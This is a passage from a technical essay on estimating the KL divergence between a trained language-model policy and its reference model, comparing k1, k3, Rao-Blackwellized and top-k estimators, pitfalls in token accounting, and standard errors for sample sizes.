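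If a report gives only the mean of the per-response means, readers can still calculate an upper bound on the average total KL if they know the longest response length. Each response's total is at most its per-token mean times that length. With a mean of means of 0.055 nats per token and a longest response of 1,900 tokens, the average total is therefore at most 0.055 × 1,900 = 104.5 nats, regardless of which responses have the higher per-token KL. This bound requires each response's mean to be computed from exact next-token KLs, which cannot be negative.

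Both conventions are in use. The sample code in Lambert's book sums each model's token log-probabilities over the sequence and takes the difference, which estimates the whole-response KL. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the exact next-token KL at each position, averages it within each completion, and reports the mean and standard deviation of those averages. It also reports separate averages for text spans labelled as supported and as not supported. These span averages are a sensible way to locate where a policy differs from its base model, but calculating a whole-response value from them would also require the span lengths and the KL on the remaining tokens.

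Some papers instead plot the average KL at each position. The area under such a curve is not the whole-response KL either, because late positions average over only the responses long enough to reach them. In the original two-response case, the curve is 0.055 nats for the first 100 positions and 0.01 for the next 1,800, so its area is 5.5 + 18 = 23.5 nats. Only half of the responses get past position 100, so the later part should be multiplied by one half, which gives the correct value of 5.5 + 9 = 14.5 nats.

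### Which tokens belong in the sum

The chain rule includes the end-of-response token because the policy samples it like any other token. Code that drops it from the sum omits any divergence in the probability of stopping. In the extreme case of Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, an empty reply consists only of the end token, so a log that leaves it out would show zero even if the KL were 10 nats.

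Developers cap the length of responses during training and testing. If a response is stopped after N tokens, the sum of the per-token values over those N positions is exactly the KL between the two models' distributions over the first N tokens. This total is valid for any behavior that can appear within N tokens, or for a product that applies the same cap. It is too low when responses are allowed to run longer. For example, a policy that would have written 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each has a KL of 100 nats, but the measured value under a cap of 8,000 tokens is 80. Discarding the truncated responses is usually worse, because it removes the longest ones from the average and those tend to have the largest totals.

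When a model runs code or searches the web, some of the text in the transcript comes from the tools. The transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the tools' outputs. Given the same request, a tool returns each output with the same probability whichever model sent the request, so the tool's factors cancel in the log-ratio. Tool tokens therefore contribute nothing to the transcript's KL, and the code that computes it should leave them out.

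If the code includes tokens from tool text, the KL total also measures how differently the two models predict text that neither of them generated. This inflates the total when the code uses exact next-token KLs. With the plain log-ratio, the total can be too high or too low, because the tool text was not sampled from the policy.

Counting tool tokens in the denominator can also distort the per-token mean. Suppose the policy wrote 500 tokens of a 5,000-token transcript, with a total KL of 10 nats. The mean is 0.02 nats per token over the policy's own tokens and 0.002 over the whole transcript. A reader who multiplied 0.002 by the policy's 500 tokens would get 1 nat instead of 10. Padding, the filler that brings the responses in a batch to equal length, causes the same error if the code counts it.

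Some algorithms keep updates stable by masking tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy sampled them. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this zeroes parts of the loss but changes neither the current policy nor the copy that generated the batch, so the divergence between them stays the same. The same logic applies to KL from the reference model. A log that reuses the training mask would drop the tokens that contribute most to the total. If 995 tokens have 0.001 nats each and 5 tokens have 2 nats each, the total is about 11 nats, but only about 1 nat without those 5 tokens.

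### Token sequences, strings and answers

So far K has covered token sequences, which are what the software works with, but users see text, and often only the final answer. The KL over token sequences is at least as large as the KL over what users see.

The decomposition used to prove the binary-KL inequality holds for any number of groups. The original KL equals the KL between the group probabilities plus the average KL within groups, weighted by the policy's group probabilities. The within-group term is never negative, so recording only the group cannot raise the KL. If each group contains all the token sequences that spell the same text, the KL over strings is at most the KL over token sequences.

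Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that a tokenizer turns each string into one standard token sequence, but a model can produce the same string from other tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "the", but the model could also write "t" followed by "he". Even the phrase "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible encodings. Suppose a reference model and a policy both always write "the", but the reference model uses the single token 99.9 percent of the time and the policy uses it half the time. The KL over token sequences is 2.8 nats, while the KL over strings is zero.

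In ordinary training this gap is probably small. Vieira and colleagues prove that ruling out non-standard encodings reduces a model's divergence from the true distribution of tokenized text by −log Z, where Z is the probability that the model writes a standard encoding. If Z is 99 percent, the reduction is about 0.01 nats. This isn't the divergence between policy and reference model, but the result suggests that non-standard encodings matter little unless training has pushed the policy towards them.

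For reasoning models, the whole-response KL can be much larger than the KL over answers. It equals the KL over answers plus the average KL between the two models' reasoning, given the answer. If training made a model reason in a different language but reach the same answers with the same probabilities, the whole-response KL could be 60 nats while the KL over answers was zero. Users might therefore notice no change even when the reported value is large. In a budget argument about answers, the whole-response KL is still a valid upper bound, but it may be far too loose to be useful.

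Summing the KL over the answer tokens alone does not give a tighter bound on the KL over answers, because the sum can fall well below the true value. In the refusal example, suppose that the model decides in its reasoning whether to comply. Both models help after reasoning that ends in "I will help" and refuse after "I should refuse". Given the reasoning, they agree on every answer token, so the answer tokens have a KL of zero. Yet the rate of compliant answers has risen from 10 to 50 percent, and the true KL over answers is 0.51 nats. Calculating that value requires each model's total probability for an answer across every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible for long traces. The sum over all the tokens the policy wrote is a safer limit on the KL over answers.

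### Where in a response the KL sits

The inequality uses only the total divergence, K, so it applies equally whether the divergence is at one token or spread over thousands. The distribution across tokens does matter a good deal when applying a mean from one set of responses to another.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements. It compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests, and found that the KL was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. The opening words strongly affect whether a model refuses. When base Llama 2 was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The per-token KL values don't add up to a whole-response KL, because they were measured on answers from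 a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They show how the chat and base models would continue text that the chat model would seldom write.

Another measurement by Qi and colleagues does use the policy's own responses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured its KL from the original chat model, which was again largest at the early tokens. After six gradient steps, the rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. By the binary-KL inequality, this increase requires a whole-response KL of at least 3.3 nats, averaged over the test prompts. Over a 300-token response, 3.3 nats is 0.011 per token, so a model can lose nearly all its refusals with a per-token mean of only about 0.01.

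*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the early concentration. A model tends to continue as it began, so once it has written the first words of a refusal, it needs little training to produce the rest. The paper derives that the gradient at late positions is therefore small, so updating the base model mainly changes its predictions at early positions.

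Safety training doesn't always produce this pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to think through whether a request is safe, and plots the KL from the base model at each position. The KL stays high through the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but is very low throughout on general prompts.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics produces another pattern, with large changes at a few scattered positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO, along responses that the trained versions wrote to AIME problems. Divergence is close to zero at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. On average, it is highest at the start of a response, falls in the middle and rises slightly at the end, but individual responses have spikes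 throughout.

The few token positions that changed account for the improvement. The team had the base model write responses, but substituted tokens from the SimpleRL version where the two models disagreed strongly. About 38 effective substitutions per response, under 4 percent of tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8 to over 25 percent, roughly the SimpleRL version's level. With the DAPO version, which had improved more, about 280 substitutions raised accuracy from 8 to over 44 percent.

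The chain rule can't be applied to any of these divergences, because the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. If a policy always picks a token to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a thousand, the KL at that position is 6.9 nats, and at one in a million it is 13.8 nats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 nats in both cases. The cap keeps rare extremes from dominating a plot, but a budget argument depends on those extremes.

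In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) instead count how often the trained model's most likely next token differs from the base model's. Across four pairs of base and trained models, this happened at 1.0 to 4.1 percent of positions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The disagreements occurred where the base model was uncertain, and the trained model's choice ranked, on average, about second among the base model's most likely tokens. They made the comparison along the base model's responses, always taking the most likely token.

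A count like this is a poor guide to KL. If a policy raises the probability of the most likely token from 55 to 95 percent and lowers that of one alternative from 45 to 5, the most likely token stays the same, but the position still contributes 0.41 nats. Ten such positions add up to about 4 nats with no disagreements in Akgül and colleagues' sense.

The choice of summary statistic also matters when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If 20 positions in a 1,000-token response have a KL of 0.5 nats each and the rest have zero, the total is 10 nats and the mean is 0.01 nats per token, but the median is zero. A median per-token KL therefore cannot be converted into a mean or a whole-response total.

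Fine-tuning on example responses spreads its changes more widely than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on examples had a much larger KL from their starting model than models trained by reinforcement learning, on both reasoning and other tasks. *Sparse but Critical* found elevated divergence across the entire response after this kind of fine-tuning. A KL that covers only the reinforcement learning stage may therefore omit most of the change.

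The chain rule gives a nat of KL the same weight at every token position, but divergence early in a response can affect more of the text that follows. This makes a uniform per-token limit looser as responses grow, so the training method in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights its limit by position and adds a budget for the divergence accumulated so far. Like clipping, the method restrains single updates and does not cap the KL from the reference model.

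Because KL is spread unevenly across tokens, it is risky to apply a per-token mean from short responses to long ones. Suppose a policy has a total of 5 nats in its first 10 tokens and 0.001 nats at every later token. Over 500 tokens the total is about 5.5 nats, or 0.011 per token. Multiplying that mean by 10,000 gives an estimate of 110 nats for a 10,000-token response, but the true total is about 15. The estimate would be too low if the policy has changed mainly in how it checks and revises its work late in a long response, since short responses would contain almost none of that change. The multiplication is reliable only when the mean and the length come from the same responses.

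## Choosing an estimator

After sampling responses from the policy, a developer has to choose a formula to turn the responses' log-probabilities into a KL value. The choice can change the result noticeably. In one experiment with GPT-2, the k3 formula averaged 6.28 nats and the k1 formula averaged 6.76 nats on the same responses.

A formula is unbiased if its average over everything the policy could write equals the true KL. An unbiased formula can still be far off on a particular sample, and its standard deviation measures the typical size of these errors. Underestimating K is the dangerous error in a budget argument.

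### Three formulas from one log-ratio

Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a sampled response and w for e^(−ℓ), which is the reference model's probability for that response divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post from March of that year, compared three estimators:

$$k_1 = \ell \qquad\qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2 \qquad\qquad k_3 = \ell + w - 1$$

Schulman wanted a diagnostic he could compute from only the log-probabilities of the sampled items, and he had been using k2 in his own code. All three formulas require responses sampled from the policy being measured.

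Since the KL divergence is the average of ℓ, k1 is unbiased, but it can be negative for a single response.

To get k3, Schulman added w − 1, which averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1$$

So k3 has the same average as k1 and is also unbiased, as long as the policy can produce every response that the reference model can. The sum behind the average of w covers only responses the policy can produce. If the reference model gives a total probability of m to other responses, w averages 1 − m and k3 is too low by m on average.

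k3 cannot be negative. Since ℓ = −ln w, k3 equals (w − 1) − ln w, and the curve of ln w never rises above its tangent at w = 1, which is the line w − 1. k3 is zero only when w = 1, meaning that the two models assign the response the same probability.

As half of a square, k2 cannot be negative either, but it is biased. Expanding e^(−ℓ) as a power series gives

$$k_3 = \frac{\ell^2}{2} - \frac{\ell^3}{6} + \frac{\ell^4}{24} - \cdots$$

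and k2 keeps only the first term. The missing terms are negligible when the log-ratios are small, but they matter once the models differ substantially.

### Two coins

Suppose each response is a single coin flip. The reference model is a fair coin, and the policy is a biased one.

| | 55/45 policy | 90/10 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True KL (nats) | 0.0050 | 0.368 |
| k1: average and standard deviation | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.368 ± 0.66 |
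| k2: average and standard deviation | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.285 ± 0.34 |
| k3: average and standard deviation | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 | 0.368 ± 0.67 |

For the 55/45 policy, k1 gives 0.095 on heads and −0.105 on tails, so a single flip is a very noisy estimate of the KL, which is 0.005. k3 gives 0.0044 on heads and 0.0058 on tails. Its standard deviation is about 150 times smaller because, when ℓ is small, w − 1 is close to −ℓ and cancels nearly all of ℓ.

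For the 90/10 policy this advantage disappears. On tails, w is now 5, so k3 gives 2.39 and k1 gives −1.61. On heads, k3 gives 0.14 and k1 gives 0.59. The correction changes the estimate on tails from far too low to far too high, and the estimates are no closer on average.

In the same example, k2 averages 0.285, which is 23 percent too low. Schulman found that k2 averaged 25 percent too high for two normal distributions whose true KL was 0.5. A reader who doesn't know the shapes of the two distributions therefore can't tell whether a k2 value is too high or too low, and can't correct it.

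Schulman also used his bell curves to compare how noisy the estimators are. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value and that of k3 was 1.42 times. At a KL of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7. He concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. That is fair for those cases, but 0.5 was the largest KL he tried, and the KL between two language models over whole responses is often many times larger.

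### k3 on whole responses

A response's log-ratio is a sum of many token terms, so a normal distribution is a reasonable first model for it, provided no few tokens dominate. Let ℓ have mean K and variance σ². For a normal variable, e^(−ℓ) averages exp(−K + σ²/2). This average has to be 1, as shown above, so

$$\sigma^2 = 2K$$

The KL divergence therefore fixes the entire distribution of log-ratios in this model. It also fixes the variance of the correction term:

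$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1 = e^{-2K + 2\sigma^2} - 1 = e^{2K} - 1$$

The variance of k1 is proportional to K, while that of the correction grows exponentially with K. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of ℓ and w is the negative of the sum of the KL and the forward KL. In the normal model the two divergences are equal, so the covariance is −2K and the variance of k3 is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K.

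| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 6.8 | 3.7 | about 900 |
| 20 | 6.3 | about 485 million |

k1 and k3 are equally noisy when the KL is about 0.63 nats. Below that k3 is better, and above it k3 soon becomes too noisy to be useful. The main advantage of k3 is that it can't be negative, but this matters less at higher KL, since only about 3 percent of responses have a negative log-ratio at 6.8 nats. The average of k2 in this model is K + K²/2, which is about 30 nats when the true KL is 6.8.

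Weighting the policy's responses by w gives the reference model's distribution, under which the log-ratio is centred on −K instead of K. Half of the average of w therefore comes from responses with a log-ratio below −K. When K is 6.76 nats, the policy produces such a response about once in 8,500 draws. A sample of ordinary size usually contains too few of them, so k3 is usually too low and, very rarely, enormous.

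Because w is always positive, the average of k3 can't be more than 1 nat below the average of k1 on the same responses. A reader who has only a whole-response k3 value can therefore add 1 nat to get an upper bound on the average of k1.

### The Rao-Blackwellized estimator

At each position, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but k1 uses only the probability of the token that the policy happened to pick. Amini and colleagues proposed using all of them:

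$$\mathrm{RB}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \; \sum_{v \in V} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here V is the vocabulary, including the end-of-response token. The inner sum is the exact next-token KL from the chain rule, so only the prefixes depend on what the policy sampled. The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem. If you replace a random quantity with its average given partial information, the mean stays the same and the variance cannot rise. In this case the random quantity is the log-ratio of one token, and the partial information is the prefix before it.

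By the chain rule, the average of this sum over the policy's responses is the whole-response KL, so the estimator is unbiased. The sum can't be negative because every inner sum is a KL divergence.

Amini and colleagues also state that the variance of the Rao-Blackwellized estimator never exceeds that of k1. This is true at a single position, but their proof for whole responses uses an independent copy of the response for each position, whereas the positions of a real response depend on one another. In a small counterexample, the reference model writes "A" 20 percent of the time, "BC" 20 percent and "BD" 60 percent, and the policy writes "A" or "BC" with equal probability. Both of the policy's responses have a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916, so k1 gives the exact KL every time. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.22 for "A" and 1.61 for "BC", because after "B" the policy always writes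 "C", which the reference model does only a quarter of the time. Its average is correct, but its standard deviation is 0.69, compared with zero for k1.

The policy in this example is the reference model restricted to two acceptable responses. Training on a pass/fail reward with a small β pushes a policy towards this kind of restriction. In the limit, every response the policy produces has the same log-ratio, ln(1/e), where e is the reference model's pass rate, so k1 may do unexpectedly well on policies trained this way. A developer can compute both estimators on the same responses and compare their spreads before choosing one.

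### k3 one token at a time

Training libraries usually apply k3 to each token rather than to the whole response, which gives it very different properties. By the chain rule, the sum of the per-token values is an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL, but only if the policy sampled the tokens, a condition stated in PyTorch's documentation. For k1, both methods give the same result because the per-token log-ratios add up to the whole-response log-ratio.

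The 55/45 coin shows how large the difference can be. If a response consists of 1,350 flips, the total KL is 6.76 nats.

| Estimator, for one response of 1,350 flips | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 6.76 | 3.7 |
| k3 applied to the whole response | 6.76 | about 880 |
| k3 applied to each flip, then summed | 6.76 | 0.025 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0 |

k3 works best when the KL is very small, as it is for each flip, and the errors from separate flips largely cancel. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator has no error because the next-token KL is the same at every position, regardless of what came before.

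Unlike this coin, a language model can change a great deal at a few positions during training. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal token a probability of 50 percent at some position, and training has cut this to 0.1 percent. The KL at that position is 0.685 nats. In 999 draws out of 1,000, the policy samples another token and k3 returns 0.19. In the remaining draw, k3 returns 493. The standard deviation of k3 is 15.6, about 70 times that of k1, which returns 0.69 in the common case and −6.21 in the rare one.

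So per-token k3 works well for small changes spread over many tokens but badly for tokens that training has almost eliminated. In a response with ten positions where a token has been almost eliminated, the typical k3 total would be 1.9 nats against a true value of 6.9. Per-token k3 will usually be too low for a policy that has lost its refusals, which is where accuracy matters most for a safety argument. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.685 nats at each of these positions on every draw, because its value doesn't depend on whether the policy samples the rare token.

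### The GPT-2 comparison

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a small language model, using a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews as the reference. To make the policy, they sampled four continuations per prompt, used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one in each of the six pairs, and trained on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

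The test used 512 reviews, each cut to its first two to eight tokens. For each fragment, 4,000 continuations were sampled from the policy, and each estimator was computed from groups of 1, 5 or 10 continuations. The k3 tested was the whole-response version.

| Estimator | Average KL (nats) | Spread, 1 response per prompt | Spread, 5 responses | Spread, 10 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
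| k1 | 6.76 | ± 0.16 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 | ± 2.54 | ± 1.13 | ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted weight on w − 1 | 6.76 | ± 0.16 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 | ± 0.16 | ± 0.07 | ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | ± 0.11 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.03 |

The spreads appear to be standard deviations of the average over all 512 prompts. If so, the standard deviation for a single response is √512 ≈ 22.6 times as large, or 3.6 nats for k1. The normal model predicts √(2 × 6.76) ≈ 3.7 nats, so it describes the bulk of these log-ratios well.

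The Rao-Blackwellized estimator reduced the standard deviation by about 30 percent and the variance by about half, a useful gain but much smaller than in the coin example. The remaining variance comes from differences between prefixes, since only some continuations pass through positions where the two models differ greatly.

The two other variants in the table did not help because both were practically k1. One is a version of k3 that multiplies w − 1 by the weight that minimises the variance, which Amini and colleagues estimated from 1,000 samples. In the normal model, the best weight is 2K/(e^(2K) − 1), or about 0.00002 at 6.76 nats, so almost nothing is added to k1. The other, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each distinct response by its probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. When almost every response in the sample is unique, these weights are nearly equal,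 as they are in k1.

The average over prompts hides large differences between them. When Amini and colleagues plotted the estimates for a positive, a neutral and a negative opening, the standard deviation of k3 was extremely large on the neutral and negative ones. A policy trained to be positive diverges most from the reference model when a review begins negatively, so w can take huge values there. Across all the prompts, k3 had many outliers, k1 and the fitted version were about equally noisy, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimator consistently had the lowest spread. A developer who tested k3 on only a few easy prompts could wrongly conclude that it was safe to use.

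### Why k3 came out low

An unbiased estimator should not be 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this error to numerical instability in the calculation of w. The sample may also have missed part of the reference model's probability mass.

Since k3 equals k1 plus w − 1, the gap between their averages on the same responses (6.28 for k3 and 6.76 for k1) means that w averaged 0.52 instead of 1. The k3 average was 6.28 at every group size, but this isn't further evidence, because regrouping the same 4,000 responses can't change their overall average.

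Ordinary rounding doesn't readily produce such a gap, because errors in the log-ratio that are symmetric around zero raise the average of its exponential and so would make k3 too high. The numerical explanation could still be right if, for example, the program clipped or discarded very large ratios, which would make k3 too low.

Responses missing from the sample would lower k3 but barely change k1. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of review 48 percent of the time, and the policy writes it once in 10 million draws. Each such review has a w of 4.8 million and a log-ratio of −15.4. This kind of review contributes 0.48 to the true average of w, but only about −0.0000015 nats to the KL. The experiment drew about two million responses, so it probably would have drawn none of these reviews. k3 would then be 0.48 too low and k1 would be correct to two decimal places, which is the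 pattern in the table.

The spread of k3 supports the same conclusion. The reported ± 2.54 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 57 for a single response. The normal model predicts about 860 over all possible responses, but roughly 80 over those that two million draws would usually include. The measured 57 is much closer to 80, as expected if the most extreme responses were never sampled.

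But the normal model can't explain the whole gap in the average. If every prompt had a KL of 6.76 nats, two million draws would typically put the average of w near 0.9, making k3 only 0.1 nats too low. If half the prompts had a KL of 13 nats and the other half 0.5, the shortfall would be about 0.3 nats. For a shortfall of 0.48 nats, the policy would have to suppress some responses more strongly than a normal distribution allows. That is plausible here because the reference model was trained on film reviews and fine-tuning rewarded only positive ones. Amini and colleagues trace the extreme values of w to negative reviews that were likely under the reference model.

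The probability of reviews that were never sampled could therefore explain the full gap, but the published averages do not rule out a numerical fault as well. Sampling from the reference model would help distinguish the two explanations. If unsampled reviews are responsible, about half of the reference model's reviews should have log-ratios around −14 or lower, which would make them too rare under the policy to appear in two million draws.

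The same comparison takes little computation and works as a check on any set of samples. If w averages well below 1, the sample has missed responses that are likely under the reference model, and any whole-response k3 value computed from it is too low.

### Effects on training

Amini and colleagues also trained models with a KL penalty based on either k1 or the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. They used a policy-gradient method on the same film-review task, with the sentiment classifier's score as the reward, and ran each set-up five times. The k1 runs ended with widely varying rewards and KL values, while the Rao-Blackwellized runs were consistent with one another.

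They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and identified the Pareto front, which consists of the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. The Rao-Blackwellized runs produced 76 percent of the models on the front, and 95 percent of those with a KL below 5 nats. If the estimators were equally good, we would expect about half. Both results were statistically significant in a permutation test.

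This is good evidence that a less noisy penalty helps training, at least for a small model on one simple task, but it has little bearing on whether a reported KL is accurate. Amini and colleagues measured the KL of both groups with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator and saw the same overall trend with k1. Training also depends on an estimator's gradient, which can be wrong even when its average value is right.

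### Cost, and the top-k estimator

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs little extra computation, because a model must already compute a score for every token in the vocabulary to sample one, and summing over these scores takes little work compared with producing them. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used the estimator as the penalty when training an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model and called the added computation negligible. They also found that it removed the need for a separate term to regulate the randomness of the model's output.

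Memory can be a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens has 1.5 billion next-token probabilities per model, or about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Zhang and Ba proposed the top-k estimator in February 2026 to reduce this. At each position it computes the KL terms exactly for the k tokens that the policy considers most likely, and estimates the rest from a single extra token z, drawn from the remaining vocabulary in proportion to the policy's probabilities:

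$$\sum_{v \in \mathrm{top}\text{-}k} \pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)} \;+\; m\,\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}$$

Here m is the policy's total probability outside the top k, and every probability is conditional on the prefix. The estimator is unbiased because z equals a given token v with probability π(v)/m. Multiplying by m cancels the denominator, so the second term averages to the part of the sum that the first term leaves out. The estimator equals the exact next-token KL when k is the vocabulary size, and k1 when k = 0. Memory grows with k instead of with the vocabulary, so at k = 32 the 1.5 billion numbers become 320,000, plus the extra tokens.

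A three-token vocabulary shows how the top-k estimator behaves. Suppose the policy's probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the reference model's are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. The true KL is 0.059 nats. With k = 1, the exact term is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.049. The extra token adds 0.179 if it is the second token, which happens 60 percent of the time, and nothing if it is the third. The estimate is therefore either 0.131 or −0.049, with a mean of 0.059. Its standard deviation is 0.088, compared with 0.44 for k1. Unlike the full sum, the top-k estimate can be negative.

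Zhang and Ba prove that, at any single position, the top-k estimator's variance is no higher than that of k1 with the same sampling distribution. They measured the accuracy of gradients, not KL values, by comparing estimated gradients with exact ones on artificial pairs of distributions over 32,000 tokens. The policy's 32 most likely tokens held between 20 and 90 percent of its probability. The top-k estimator had a smaller error than the sampled one in every setting.

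In the artificial setting, a truncated version that leaves out the extra token had the smaller gradient error until the number of samples passed a certain threshold, after which its bias outweighed its lower noise. In a test of the forward-KL version on seven question-answering datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with k = 32 averaged 42.2 percent without the extra token and 42.3 percent with it.

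Leaving out the tail may therefore do almost no harm in training, but it is riskier when reporting a KL value. In the three-token example, the truncated sum is −0.049 at every draw, so taking more samples will not correct it. The omitted tokens are unlikely under the policy, but some may be far less likely still under the reference model, and those add the most to the KL. A developer who reports a top-k value should state k and whether the calculation included the tail.

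A developer who measures the KL only once, after training, seldom needs this approximation. The measurement requires no gradients, so a program can process a few hundred positions at a time, keep the exact KL for each and discard the probabilities. If only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens remain, as in many saved training logs, the exact sum can't be computed, and k1 is the best choice for a whole-response value. k1 is noisier than per-token k3 when the changes are small, but its accuracy doesn't depend on rare, enormous values of w.

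## Deciding how many samples are enough

A KL estimate comes from a limited number of responses to a limited number of prompts. Sampling more of either reduces the random error, and a developer can report how much error remains. But a sample can miss rare responses that contribute much of the divergence, and the reported error won't show that they are missing.

### Standard errors with several responses per prompt

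The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would show if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random, samples m responses to each, and averages the log-ratios. Then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\mathrm{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\mathrm{within}}}{nm}}$$

V_between is the variance of the true KL across prompts. V_within is the variance of the log-ratio among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for benchmark scores, and it applies to any average with the same structure.

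Extra responses per prompt reduce only the second term. Suppose the KL averages 6 nats, with a variance of 16 between prompts and 12 within them.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.26 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.13 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.40, however many responses are drawn. If the claim concerns only those 100 prompts, the first term disappears and more responses keep reducing the standard error. The ± 0.16 that Amini and colleagues report for k1 seems to be this narrower kind of error, since they drew new responses to the same 512 prompts each time.

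A common mistake is to treat all the responses as independent. For 100 prompts with 16 responses each, this gives a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.41. The correct standard error comes from averaging the KL estimates for each prompt's responses, then dividing the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100.

Prompts can also be related, for example when a test set contains one harmful request in twenty wordings. The developer should then treat each group of related prompts as a unit. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

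The best number of responses per prompt depends on cost. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of reading a prompt}}{\text{cost of writing a response}} \cdot \frac{V_{\mathrm{within}}}{V_{\mathrm{between}}}}$$

or 1, if the formula gives less than 1. With the variances above, one response per prompt is best unless reading a prompt costs more than writing a response. If the prompts are long documents that cost 12 times as much to read as a short answer costs to write, the best number is 3. A pilot run with at least two responses per prompt is enough to estimate both variances.

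### How many responses one prompt needs

For a single prompt, only the variance of the log-ratio matters. In the normal model from the previous section, this variance is 2K, where K is the true KL. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same relation as an approximation for real models. When the divergence is small, the relation holds approximately even if the log-ratio isn't normally distributed, because the k2 estimator, which is half the squared log-ratio, averages close to K. The squared log-ratio therefore averages close to 2K.

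The standard error of k1 with m responses is therefore √(2K/m). Setting this to a tenth of K gives

$$m = \frac{200}{K}$$

The table shows this number for several divergences. The last column gives the chance, also calculated from the normal model, that an average over 10 responses is negative.

| True KL (nats) | Responses for a 10 percent standard error | Chance of a negative average from 10 responses |
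| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 6% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 10 | practically zero |

Measuring a small divergence takes more responses because the noise shrinks more slowly than the divergence. When K falls by a factor of 100, the standard deviation of the log-ratio falls only by a factor of 10. At 0.02 nats, a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the divergence, so almost half of the log-ratios are negative.

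A slightly negative k1 value is normal when the policy is close to its reference model, but a value several standard errors below zero suggests a fault in the measurement. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging makes the average too high. If every prompt has a true KL of 0.02 nats and the developer draws one response for each, the average after this replacement is about 0.09 nats. When the divergence is this small and spread over many tokens, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator or per-token k3 needs far fewer responses than k1.

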